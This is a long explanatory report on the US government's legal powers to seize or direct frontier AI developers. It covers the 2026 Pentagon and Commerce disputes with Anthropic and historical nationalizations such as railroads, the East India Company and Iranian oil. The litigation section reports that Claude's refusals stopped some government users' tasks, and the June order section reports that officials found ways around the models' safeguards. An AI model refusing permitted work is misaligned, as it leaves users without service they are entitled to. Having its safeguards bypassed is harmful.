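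Export controls are better at stopping a developer quickly. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule, and the act shields most such decisions from ordinary court review. Such an order could make it very hard for a developer with foreign customers and many foreign researchers to keep running a model. But a ban on sharing weights does not give the government a copy of them or force the developer to serve the army.

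The president's emergency economic powers come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, the president can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president could use the act to freeze a foreign investor's stake in a developer or to stop sales to foreign customers. Owners keep title to frozen property, and the act allows outright confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only against foreigners who took part. The act also exempts "informational materials" from regulation, which helped TikTok block the first Trump administration's ban in court in 2020. A developer would surely argue that the exemption also covers a chatbot's answers.

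Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and order the invention kept secret if publication would harm national security. An inventor who breaks the secrecy order risks two years in prison. The order lasts a year and is renewable, and the owner can claim compensation for the damage it causes. The Act hardly affects frontier AI developers, because an order requires a patent application and developers mostly protect their training methods by keeping them secret. A separate law lets the government use any patented invention without permission and pay for it afterwards, but it doesn't cover model weights or unpatented methods.

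### Truman and the steel mills

A president might try to order a takeover even if no statute allows one. Harry Truman did this during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union had called a strike for April 9, 1952, and Truman feared that it would cut off supplies to the troops. The evening before the strike was due, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government, and the companies sued.

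In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, decided on June 2, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing seizures to settle labor disputes and decided against it. The president's power as commander in chief did not extend to taking private property at home to keep production going.

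Two statutes permitted some seizures in 1952, but the government conceded that it had not met their conditions. One, the requisition part of the Defense Production Act, has since lapsed. The other, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still law. It lets the president order articles or materials for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose operator refuses to supply them. This is probably the closest current law comes to a power to seize an unwilling supplier. But Congress wrote it for factories and mines, so the government would have to persuade a judge that access to a model is an "article" and that a rented data center is the developer's "plant".

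Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion than on Black's. Jackson sorted presidential acts into three categories. A president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorization, which adds Congress's authority to the president's own. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. When a president acts against Congress's express or implied will, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category.

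| Order to an AI developer | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give the army first use of a model already on sale | Authorized | Title I covers priority contracts, while it remains in force |
| Retrain a model to remove refusals | Disputed | Lawyers disagree about whether Title I covers a product that does not exist |
| Get approval before every release, by executive order alone | Congress silent | No statute sets up or forbids a general licensing system |
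| Hand over offices, weights and leases, by executive order alone | Against Congress's implied will | Congress ended the general requisition power and kept only narrower ones |
| The same, under a new law passed for the purpose | Authorized | Only constitutional limits remain |

The fourth row is debatable. The government could argue that a takeover belongs in the zone of twilight because Congress has never considered seizing AI weights. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld presidential orders suspending Americans' legal claims against Iran, though no statute specifically allowed the suspension. It did so partly because Congress had long accepted presidents' settling such claims. But Congress has no similar history of accepting seizures of American companies.

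*Youngstown* may also protect an AI developer less than it protected the steel companies. Truman held the mills for nearly eight weeks before the Court ruled, then returned them. A government that held a developer's computers for eight weeks could copy its model weights on the first day. A judge could order officials to destroy the copy, but the developer would have to trust them to do it.

### What Congress could add

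Congress can authorize nearly everything that existing laws leave out. It can take private property for public use if it pays, and courts define public use broadly. It has taken control of strategic industries before. A 1916 law let Woodrow Wilson take over the railroads in 1917, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear material under a government monopoly. A law for AI could cover weights, shares and code, and would also have to cover leases, because developers rent so much of their compute.

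Senator Blackburn's draft AI bill comes closest to a law for nationalizing AI developers. According to The Cairo Review, it mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The draft has not become law and gives no official any power over a developer. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, the bill will die and its supporters will have to start again.

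### Why researchers can leave

No existing power, and probably no ordinary act of Congress, could make researchers keep working for a seized developer. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime to quit a job after taking an advance on wages. Priority orders bind the company that receives them, but its employees can still resign. The Defense Production Act also provides for a pool of industry executives to serve in government, but its members are volunteers.

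Conscription is the one real exception. The Supreme Court upheld the military draft in 1918, and during the Korean War Congress authorized drafting doctors. In principle, Congress could also draft machine-learning researchers, but it would first have to restore the power to induct people, which expired in 1973. The government would then have to get creative research from unwilling draftees.

The government has more power over where researchers go next. Since 2022, export rules have restricted Americans from helping certain Chinese chipmakers, and secrecy agreements can bind people who have worked on classified projects. These measures keep knowledge from a rival but don't make researchers return to work.

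How much a developer loses when researchers resign depends on how much of its method exists only in their heads. jhallard thinks a great deal of it does, because there is no settled recipe for training a leading model, and a few specialists can determine whether a developer leads the field or sits in the middle of it. These specialists are often already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. In jhallard's invented scenario, a developer complies with an order to remove a model's refusals but takes twice as long as usual. A few senior researchers leave, and the government eventually controls a company that has fallen behind. This is one insider's guess, and it assumes that the government wins every legal fight. Departures might matter less as AI takes over more of the research. For now, though, any model the government took would probably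 start going out of date immediately.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Courts usually set it at fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. For a company with publicly traded shares, the share price is the natural starting point.

Anthropic's shares traded at around $120 in early December 2026, which implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so buying the company at that price would take nearly a third of its annual spending. If the Treasury borrowed the money at 4.5 percent, the interest would be about $100 billion a year. The founders would presumably ask for more than the market price, because their special shares give them control.

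This changes the result of the illustrative rule for when a seizure is worthwhile, p × L > C + Y + K. Raising compensation (C) from $1 trillion to $2.2 trillion raises the total cost from $1.8 trillion to $3.0 trillion. A developer's refusal of important military uses, with an expected loss of $2.5 trillion, would then no longer justify taking the company. However, the government would own a valuable company afterwards and could sell it, so its lasting cost would be smaller than the compensation it paid.

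Threats of seizure might also push the share price down before the government took anything. If the shares fell by 40 percent, the government would want to pay the reduced value, about $1.3 trillion. Courts generally disregard a fall in value that the taking itself caused, but the owners would have to show how much of the fall came from the threats rather than from other causes, such as a competitor's better model.

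A government could try to save money by taking the company only temporarily. The leading case is *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951). The government took over coal mines in 1943 to avert a strike, but left Pewee's managers running its mine and argued that it had taken nothing. The Supreme Court disagreed 5–4. Four of the justices in the majority reasoned that a government that takes over a business should bear the operating losses, just as it would keep the profits. The award was only a little over $2,000, for extra costs from a wage decision the government had put into effect.

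If officials moved an AI developer's chips from paying customers to defense work, the owners could claim compensation for the lost business. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court required the government to pay for the customers a laundry lost while the Army used it during the Second World War. An AI developer could lose far more in a few months, because its business customers can switch suppliers much faster than the laundry's could. If a temporary takeover permanently cost Anthropic a tenth of its value, the government would owe around $220 billion.

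Of the things a government could take from an AI developer, a copy of the model weights might be the cheapest, provided Congress has authorized the taking. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government would probably owe the developer compensation. But if the government guarded its copy and used it only for defense, the developer would still have its own copy and its customers, and would mainly have lost a sale to the government.

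### Europe and China

The European Union can inspect a model and bar it from the market, but it cannot take it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can test a model through its public interface or examine its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, limit the model's sale in the EU, or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

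These powers are broader than the US government's formal ones over a model's release, since the American early-access scheme is voluntary. They also give officials less room to improvise, because a published law sets out the duties and a company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. But the act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, so the Commission cannot use it to get a better model for Europe's armies. The power to nationalize stays with the member states, but the leading developers keep most of their staff and weights in the United States, so Europe's strongest threat against them is the loss of European customers.

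China's government can influence a company in many more ways. Besides registration, reviews and control of compute, The Cairo Review lists Communist Party channels, data rules, informal administrative guidance and partnerships with state-owned firms. The current five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, model evaluation and a national system for monitoring and distributing compute. Chinese law also requires organizations to cooperate with intelligence work. The state has bought small stakes with unusual rights in some internet companies. In 2021, for example, a state-backed fund took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with a board seat.

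An American official needs a statute for each step to gain the same influence, and may have to defend it in court. A Chinese official can usually just ask, relying on the company's need for permits, chips and customers. The Chinese government also has reasons to avoid formal ownership. A 2025 law reaffirms the place of private firms in the economy, and the Cairo Review notes that official plans stress attracting talent and reforming pay. The Review also finds no evidence that Chinese developers are as deeply involved with their military as Anthropic and OpenAI are with the American one. The danger it sees in China is that officials may gradually add so many demands that researchers lose the freedom to experiment, even though the company remains private.

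## The US government's disputes with Anthropic over who controls its models

In 2026 the US government twice tried to overrule Anthropic on who could use its models and for what. In March the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier because the company would not drop two limits on military use of its models. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. Both disputes test the premise that a government will not let a private company keep a veto over an important military technology.

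### The contract and its two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to work on top-secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

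The Pentagon used a version of Claude called Claude Gov, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 those terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and fire without a person deciding.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. After it handed finished models to the Pentagon or its contractors, it could not see the prompts, alter the models or switch them off. It relied mostly on the Pentagon's promise to observe the limits, and might never have known if the Pentagon had broken that promise. The company had more influence through training, because it decided how the next version would behave.

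In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar language in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so letting Anthropic keep its limits would have meant making an exception to a department-wide policy.

### From the ultimatum to the exclusion

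Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

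Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other implies that it is too important to give up. They make more sense as bargaining tactics, since either would hurt Anthropic and he needed only one to work.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google, which rent computers to Anthropic, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If they had obeyed the announcement literally, Anthropic could have lost much of its compute.

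The formal decision that Hegseth signed on March 3 was narrower. It barred Claude from Pentagon systems, including contractors' work on them, and officials had 180 days to remove it. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### The arguments on each side

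The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do. Congress and the courts decide which military operations are lawful, and a company that adds its own conditions gives officers another thing to check during a fight. Michael was understandably alarmed when, by his account, Anthropic told him in December that the military would have to call in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits.

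Michael's other example was the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as this one. Michael wrote that the executive's questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, says more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

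Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that requiring uses to be lawful was a weak safeguard, because AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei also said Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation, and he assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of Claude that the executive had asked about. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

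The Pentagon had good reasons not to depend on Claude, and Anthropic did not dispute its right to buy from another supplier. But those reasons hardly explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes boots for the army could not use it to answer customers' emails. These wider measures look like punishment, or a warning to other suppliers, and much of the litigation is about whether the law allows that.

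### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar wording, Section 3252 of the military code, which comes from a 2010 law, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
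| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on August 27 | The Pentagon won 2–1 on September 25 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures with a temporary order on March 26, and the government appealed. In her final ruling in August, she held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's authority.

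Lin thought the government had little evidence. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who suggested that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. One reason Michael gave for that distrust was the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is probably the best evidence of retaliation, because it shows that he counted public criticism towards the risk rating.

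Lin struck down the section 3252 designation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against commercial dealings with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She wrote that the Pentagon could still choose another AI vendor.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having a court manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

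Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their main argument concerns the words "any person" and "manipulate". Anthropic said the act was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority answered that the definition requires no bad motive. On its reading, manipulating a product means arranging or controlling it skillfully, and denying a function means refusing it. The majority therefore concluded that Anthropic does both when it trains Claude to refuse some of the government's tasks.

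The majority also answered Anthropic's point that it has no "kill switch". Anthropic may not be able to reach an installed copy of Claude, but the Pentagon will want newer versions, which Anthropic will also have trained. This is a better argument than Michael's claim about sabotage during a war, because nobody disputes that Anthropic shapes each new model.

The court's other factual argument is weaker. It noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from doing tasks. The refusals Lin describes happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

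The 2018 act also requires a finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had argued that the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude. But that would not have removed Claude from contractors' systems. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" instead of investigating every contractor's possible uses, and left the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

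Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in the statute covers only subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Anthropic had put its limits in a contract and defended them openly. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes her dissent in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). She warned that the decision makes a contractor a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce product limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

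The statute's text offers some support for both readings. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, which suggests it knew how to require a bad motive and mostly chose not to. But if "manipulate" covers any skillful control, it is hard to see why Congress listed sabotage separately. Kevin Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), thinks the majority relied too much on a dictionary and that Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about supply-chain security, though the majority's is not absurd.

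### Whether the Pentagon punished speech

Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. The majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the passage at length. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. It excluded the company only after Anthropic rejected the contract term.

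That timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon would not have excluded Anthropic if it had signed, but much weaker evidence that the refusal explains the size of the penalty. A customer that only dislikes a supplier's terms does not usually tell everyone else to stop dealing with it. Lin's case included Trump's ban and Hegseth's commercial boycott, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The refusal could have caused the exclusion, and resentment of Anthropic's criticism could have caused the ban and the boycott.

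The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, so both results can stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including through its contractors, but Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the wider bans.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that the Pentagon skipped the advance notice Congress required. The panel had called any such error harmless because Anthropic got a chance to respond later and the secretary still rejected its objections.

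The case was still open in November, with no settlement. Samuel Morse argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and Morse chose those cases because they went that way.

The outcome also matters for other developers. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can strongly influence how companies license their models without issuing any orders. A developer with little other business would probably give in. Anthropic could afford to refuse, although it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It might have fared much worse if Lin had not blocked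 the wider measures within a month.

### The June order on Claude Fable 5

The second dispute began after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports. According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026), the Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards.

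The department used its export-control powers, which also cover foreigners inside the United States, to restrict foreigners' access to both models. Anthropic then disabled the models for everyone worldwide. It probably had no quick way to block only foreigners, since a company that sells a chatbot usually knows a customer's email address and payment details but not their citizenship.

*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The company had a point, because people find ways around the safeguards of nearly every model, and a government that applied this standard consistently could stop almost any release. Blocking only foreigners is also a poor match for the danger, since an American criminal could bypass the safeguards in the same way.

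The government could reply that Anthropic itself had kept an earlier Mythos from general release in April because it was so good at hacking. If the safeguards on its successors did not work, every day of access was a risk, and export controls were the fastest legal tool available. That would justify a short pause while Anthropic fixed the problem, but the improvised way officials seem to have made the decision is harder to defend.

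The shutdown ended around June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best products just after launching them, and competitors had time to win over its customers.

### Voluntary early access and the NSA's use of Mythos

The government's written policy that month was much milder, since Trump's June executive order made it voluntary for developers to give the government early access to new models. But after what happened to Fable 5, a developer thinking of declining would have to consider that officials who learn about a problem late can shut the model down. This makes early access harder to refuse in practice than the order suggests, which is consistent with OpenAI's agreement to delay GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

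Meanwhile, other officials wanted more of Anthropic's technology. Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity work, after briefing senior officials at several agencies. Ten days later, Amodei had talks at the White House that the company called "productive and constructive." Around the same time, news reports cited in Lin's ruling said NASA and the NSA had begun deploying the model.

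If the reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's most powerful model within weeks of Hegseth declaring the company a risk to the Pentagon's systems. Lin saw the government's continuing interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage.

The inconsistency has a possible defense. An analyst who uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, as the NSA reportedly did, can try another tool if the model refuses a request, but a pilot or a missile crew may not have time. An agency could reasonably want Claude for one kind of work and not the other, but that reasoning supports judging each use separately, which Hegseth had declined to do.

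### The Super Intelligence Force

In September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", but on October 4 he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies, so his appointment suggests that the White House sees advanced AI at least partly as a matter of national security. The announcement alone does not give the task force new powers over private companies. It can recommend orders, but other agencies would need statutory authority to carry them out.

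Trump has since given little sign that he plans to ask Congress for such a statute. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

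These remarks are compatible with what his administration did to Anthropic, because a president can dislike general rules for AI and still want to give orders to particular companies. The lack of rules may even make such orders more likely, since officials who find a dangerous model have no ordinary procedure to follow.

### Where these events fall on the scale of state control

On the four-step scale of state control, the government reached permission, the second step, against Anthropic's will and threatened direction, the third.

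| Event | Step | What the government gained |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, February | Direction, but only as a threat | Nothing, since Anthropic refused |
| Six-month phase-out | Close to direction, though Anthropic had offered to help | Temporary continued service |
| Exclusion from Pentagon systems, March | None, since a customer stopped buying | Leverage over other suppliers |
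| NSA use of Mythos, from April | None, since Anthropic cooperated | Use of the model |
| Fable 5 order, June | Permission | A say over who could use two models, for 18 days |
| Early access under the executive order, June | Monitoring, formally voluntary | Advance knowledge of new models |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Monitoring at most | Advice and coordination |

The Fable 5 order is the only one of these disputes that counts as a seizure, because the government took control of a decision about Anthropic's models despite the company's objection. The seizure was small, since it covered only that one decision and the government gave back control within three weeks.

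The Pentagon dispute only partly supports the premise about vetoes. The Pentagon refused to accept a private veto inside its own systems, but it gave up Claude and bought from OpenAI rather than overriding the veto and getting Claude on its own terms.

There is no sign that the government took model weights, staff or ownership from Anthropic in either dispute. Anthropic had agreed to have copies of Claude Gov on military systems and its own engineers at the NSA.

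## Earlier cases of states taking over private enterprises

The US government took no weights, staff or shares from Anthropic in 2026, so people who predict a full takeover rely on older cases. They most often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but it took very little from private owners. Wartime railroads, the East India Company, foreign-owned oil fields and the Chinese payments company Ant Group are better comparisons.

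### The Manhattan Project and the atomic monopoly

The US Army started the Manhattan Project in 1942 for fear that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. No company then had such a weapon or a business that might lead to one. The government paid for nearly everything, and private organizations did much of the work under contract. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. The private property that the government took was mainly land. It paid the farmers and townspeople it evicted, though many thought the price too low.

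The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further and gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material and of the plants that produced it in quantity. It canceled private patents on atomic weapons, with compensation. It also made information about weapons and fissionable material secret by law, regardless of who had discovered it. A similar clause for AI would let officials classify a developer's training methods even if the developer never applied for a patent.

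The project produced a working bomb in three years. After the war many of the leading scientists went back to their universities, and when the commission took over in January 1947 it found hardly any bombs ready for use. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed designs to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. This weakens the argument that only a government project can protect model weights from spies, although a private project might have leaked even more. Congress let companies own reactors under license from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964, but kept weapons under government control.

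The Manhattan Project differs from AI development in its funding and customers. It cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices, a small fraction of what the big cloud companies now spend on infrastructure each year. In 1942 only a government had a use for an atomic bomb or would pay for one, whereas frontier AI developers already have private investors and millions of customers. The project is therefore good evidence of what a government can build with contractors, but weak evidence of what a government would do to a company that had already built the technology itself.

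### Railroads and telephones in the First World War

Martorelli (2024) recounts in the magazine Financial History how the United States government took over the railroads during the First World War. The private operators could not cope with the surge of traffic after the country entered the war, and President Wilson took control in December 1917. He put his Treasury Secretary and son-in-law, William McAdoo, in charge of more than two million workers. McAdoo filled the supervisory posts with experienced railroad managers and told them to forget their loyalty to their own companies.

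Congress set the compensation three months later in the Federal Control Act of 1918. Each railroad could receive up to its average annual operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government kept anything the railroad earned above that, and had to return the property in substantially as good repair as it found it. A three-year average suits a mature business, but a frontier AI developer that had lost money for most of that period would get almost nothing. The act did let the president agree on another figure where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the average plainly unfair.

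Opinions differ on how well the government ran the railroads. *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*, from the National Constitution Center, credits it with more than 100,000 new railroad cars built to standard designs, and *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* judges that the system worked efficiently. But according to the official estimate Time reported, expenses exceeded receipts by $1.12 billion over 26 months, and guaranteeing the companies' earnings for six months after the handover cost another $536 million. The total was about half of federal spending in a typical year of the early 1920s. The railroads also claimed $768 million for poor maintenance.

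Congress had promised to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty, but McAdoo asked for five years of federal control. According to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*, the government had spent about $600 million on improvements in 1918 on the legal ground of wartime necessity, which ended with the armistice. McAdoo then needed the owners' cooperation for any long-term plan, and 21 months was too short to carry one out. Congress refused his request, and the owners got their railroads back on March 1, 1920. The *Transportation Act of 1920* ended federal control but left intact the president's wartime power to take over transport.

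A government that temporarily held an AI developer would face a worse version of McAdoo's problem. Tracks and locomotives were still useful after 26 months, but a model that old would be obsolete. To hand back a company worth having, officials would have to keep paying for new training runs and data centers that would later go to the owners.

The US government then took over the telephone and telegraph systems in August 1918, after Congress authorized it. A threatened strike by telegraph workers prompted the takeover, but Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who took charge, had wanted government ownership for years. AT&T, which dominated the telephone business, benefited because the government covered its interest and usual dividends and Burleson raised long-distance rates. State regulators challenged the increases and lost in the Supreme Court. Clarence Mackay, who ran the rival Postal Telegraph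 company, fought the arrangement until Burleson removed him in March 1919. The next month, a strike by telephone operators stopped most calls in New England for nearly a week. The government returned the systems to the companies at the end of July 1919.

The order was a seizure for Mackay but hardly one for AT&T, which gained higher prices and protection from state regulation. A frontier developer facing fifty sets of state rules might see the same attraction in federal control.

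### The East India Company

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, likens the power of technology companies to that of the East India Company in the early nineteenth century, when it had its own army. In 1857, a rebellion began among the company's Indian soldiers and spread across northern India. Parliament responded in 1858 by transferring the company's territories, army and debts to the Crown. The company protested in a petition drafted by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, one of its senior officials.

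By then the company had little independence left. Parliament had begun regulating it in 1773 and had given a government board the final say over its political decisions in 1784. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether under an act of 1833. For its last quarter-century the company governed India on the Crown's behalf and paid shareholders a fixed dividend of 10.5 percent out of Indian taxes. The process took 85 years and is probably the best historical example of soft nationalization ending in full state control.

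The East India Company's shareholders kept receiving their dividend until 1874, when the government bought them out at twice the face value of their stock, about £12 million. Indian taxpayers bore the cost. The government had transferred the company's European soldiers to the Crown without asking them or paying the usual enlistment bounty. Some refused orders in protest in 1859, and about 10,000 took a discharge. Britain never returned India to the company and ruled it until 1947. It is doubtful that Britain governed any better than the company had, given the famine of 1876–78, which killed millions.

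The East India Company's main asset was territory, which could not leave as employees can. The company fell because it had lost control of its own army. Predictions about AI usually assume that a government will act because a developer has succeeded too well. The Indian case suggests that a disaster caused by a company's own system might be at least as likely a trigger.

### Iran's oil in 1951

Iran's takeover of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, fits the definition of seizure better, because the owner refused to give way and lost control. The British government held most of the company's shares, however, so the owner was not purely private.

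Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, traces the quarrel between Iran and Britain over oil to a division of revenue that Iranians thought unfair. Between 1943 and 1951, Iran received 27 percent of the oil revenue it shared with Britain. Britain refused to consider an equal split, and Iran's parliament twice rejected an offer of slightly higher royalties. Prime Minister Ali Razmara, who opposed nationalization, was assassinated on March 7, 1951. Thirteen days later, parliament passed the nationalization bill of Mohammad Mossadegh, who soon became prime minister.

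The British navy enforced an embargo on Iranian oil, and the company withdrew its technicians. Production fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day in 1950 to around 20,000 in 1952. In 1953 the CIA and Britain's MI6 organized a coup against Mossadegh. The following year a consortium of foreign oil companies, with the old owner as its largest member, began running the industry. Iran kept ownership on paper and got half the profits, a better deal than it had before nationalization, but agreed to pay the old owner £25 million.

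In Saudi Arabia, American companies produced the oil through a joint venture called Aramco. In December 1950 Aramco agreed to split revenue equally with the Saudi government, which did not begin to nationalize it until 1974. Mahdavi thinks the compromise delayed nationalization by decades. He admits the causal link is hard to establish, and a comparison of two countries cannot prove it, but the case makes Sam Altman's reported suggestion of a 5 percent government stake in AI companies look like a sensible precaution against a government takeover.

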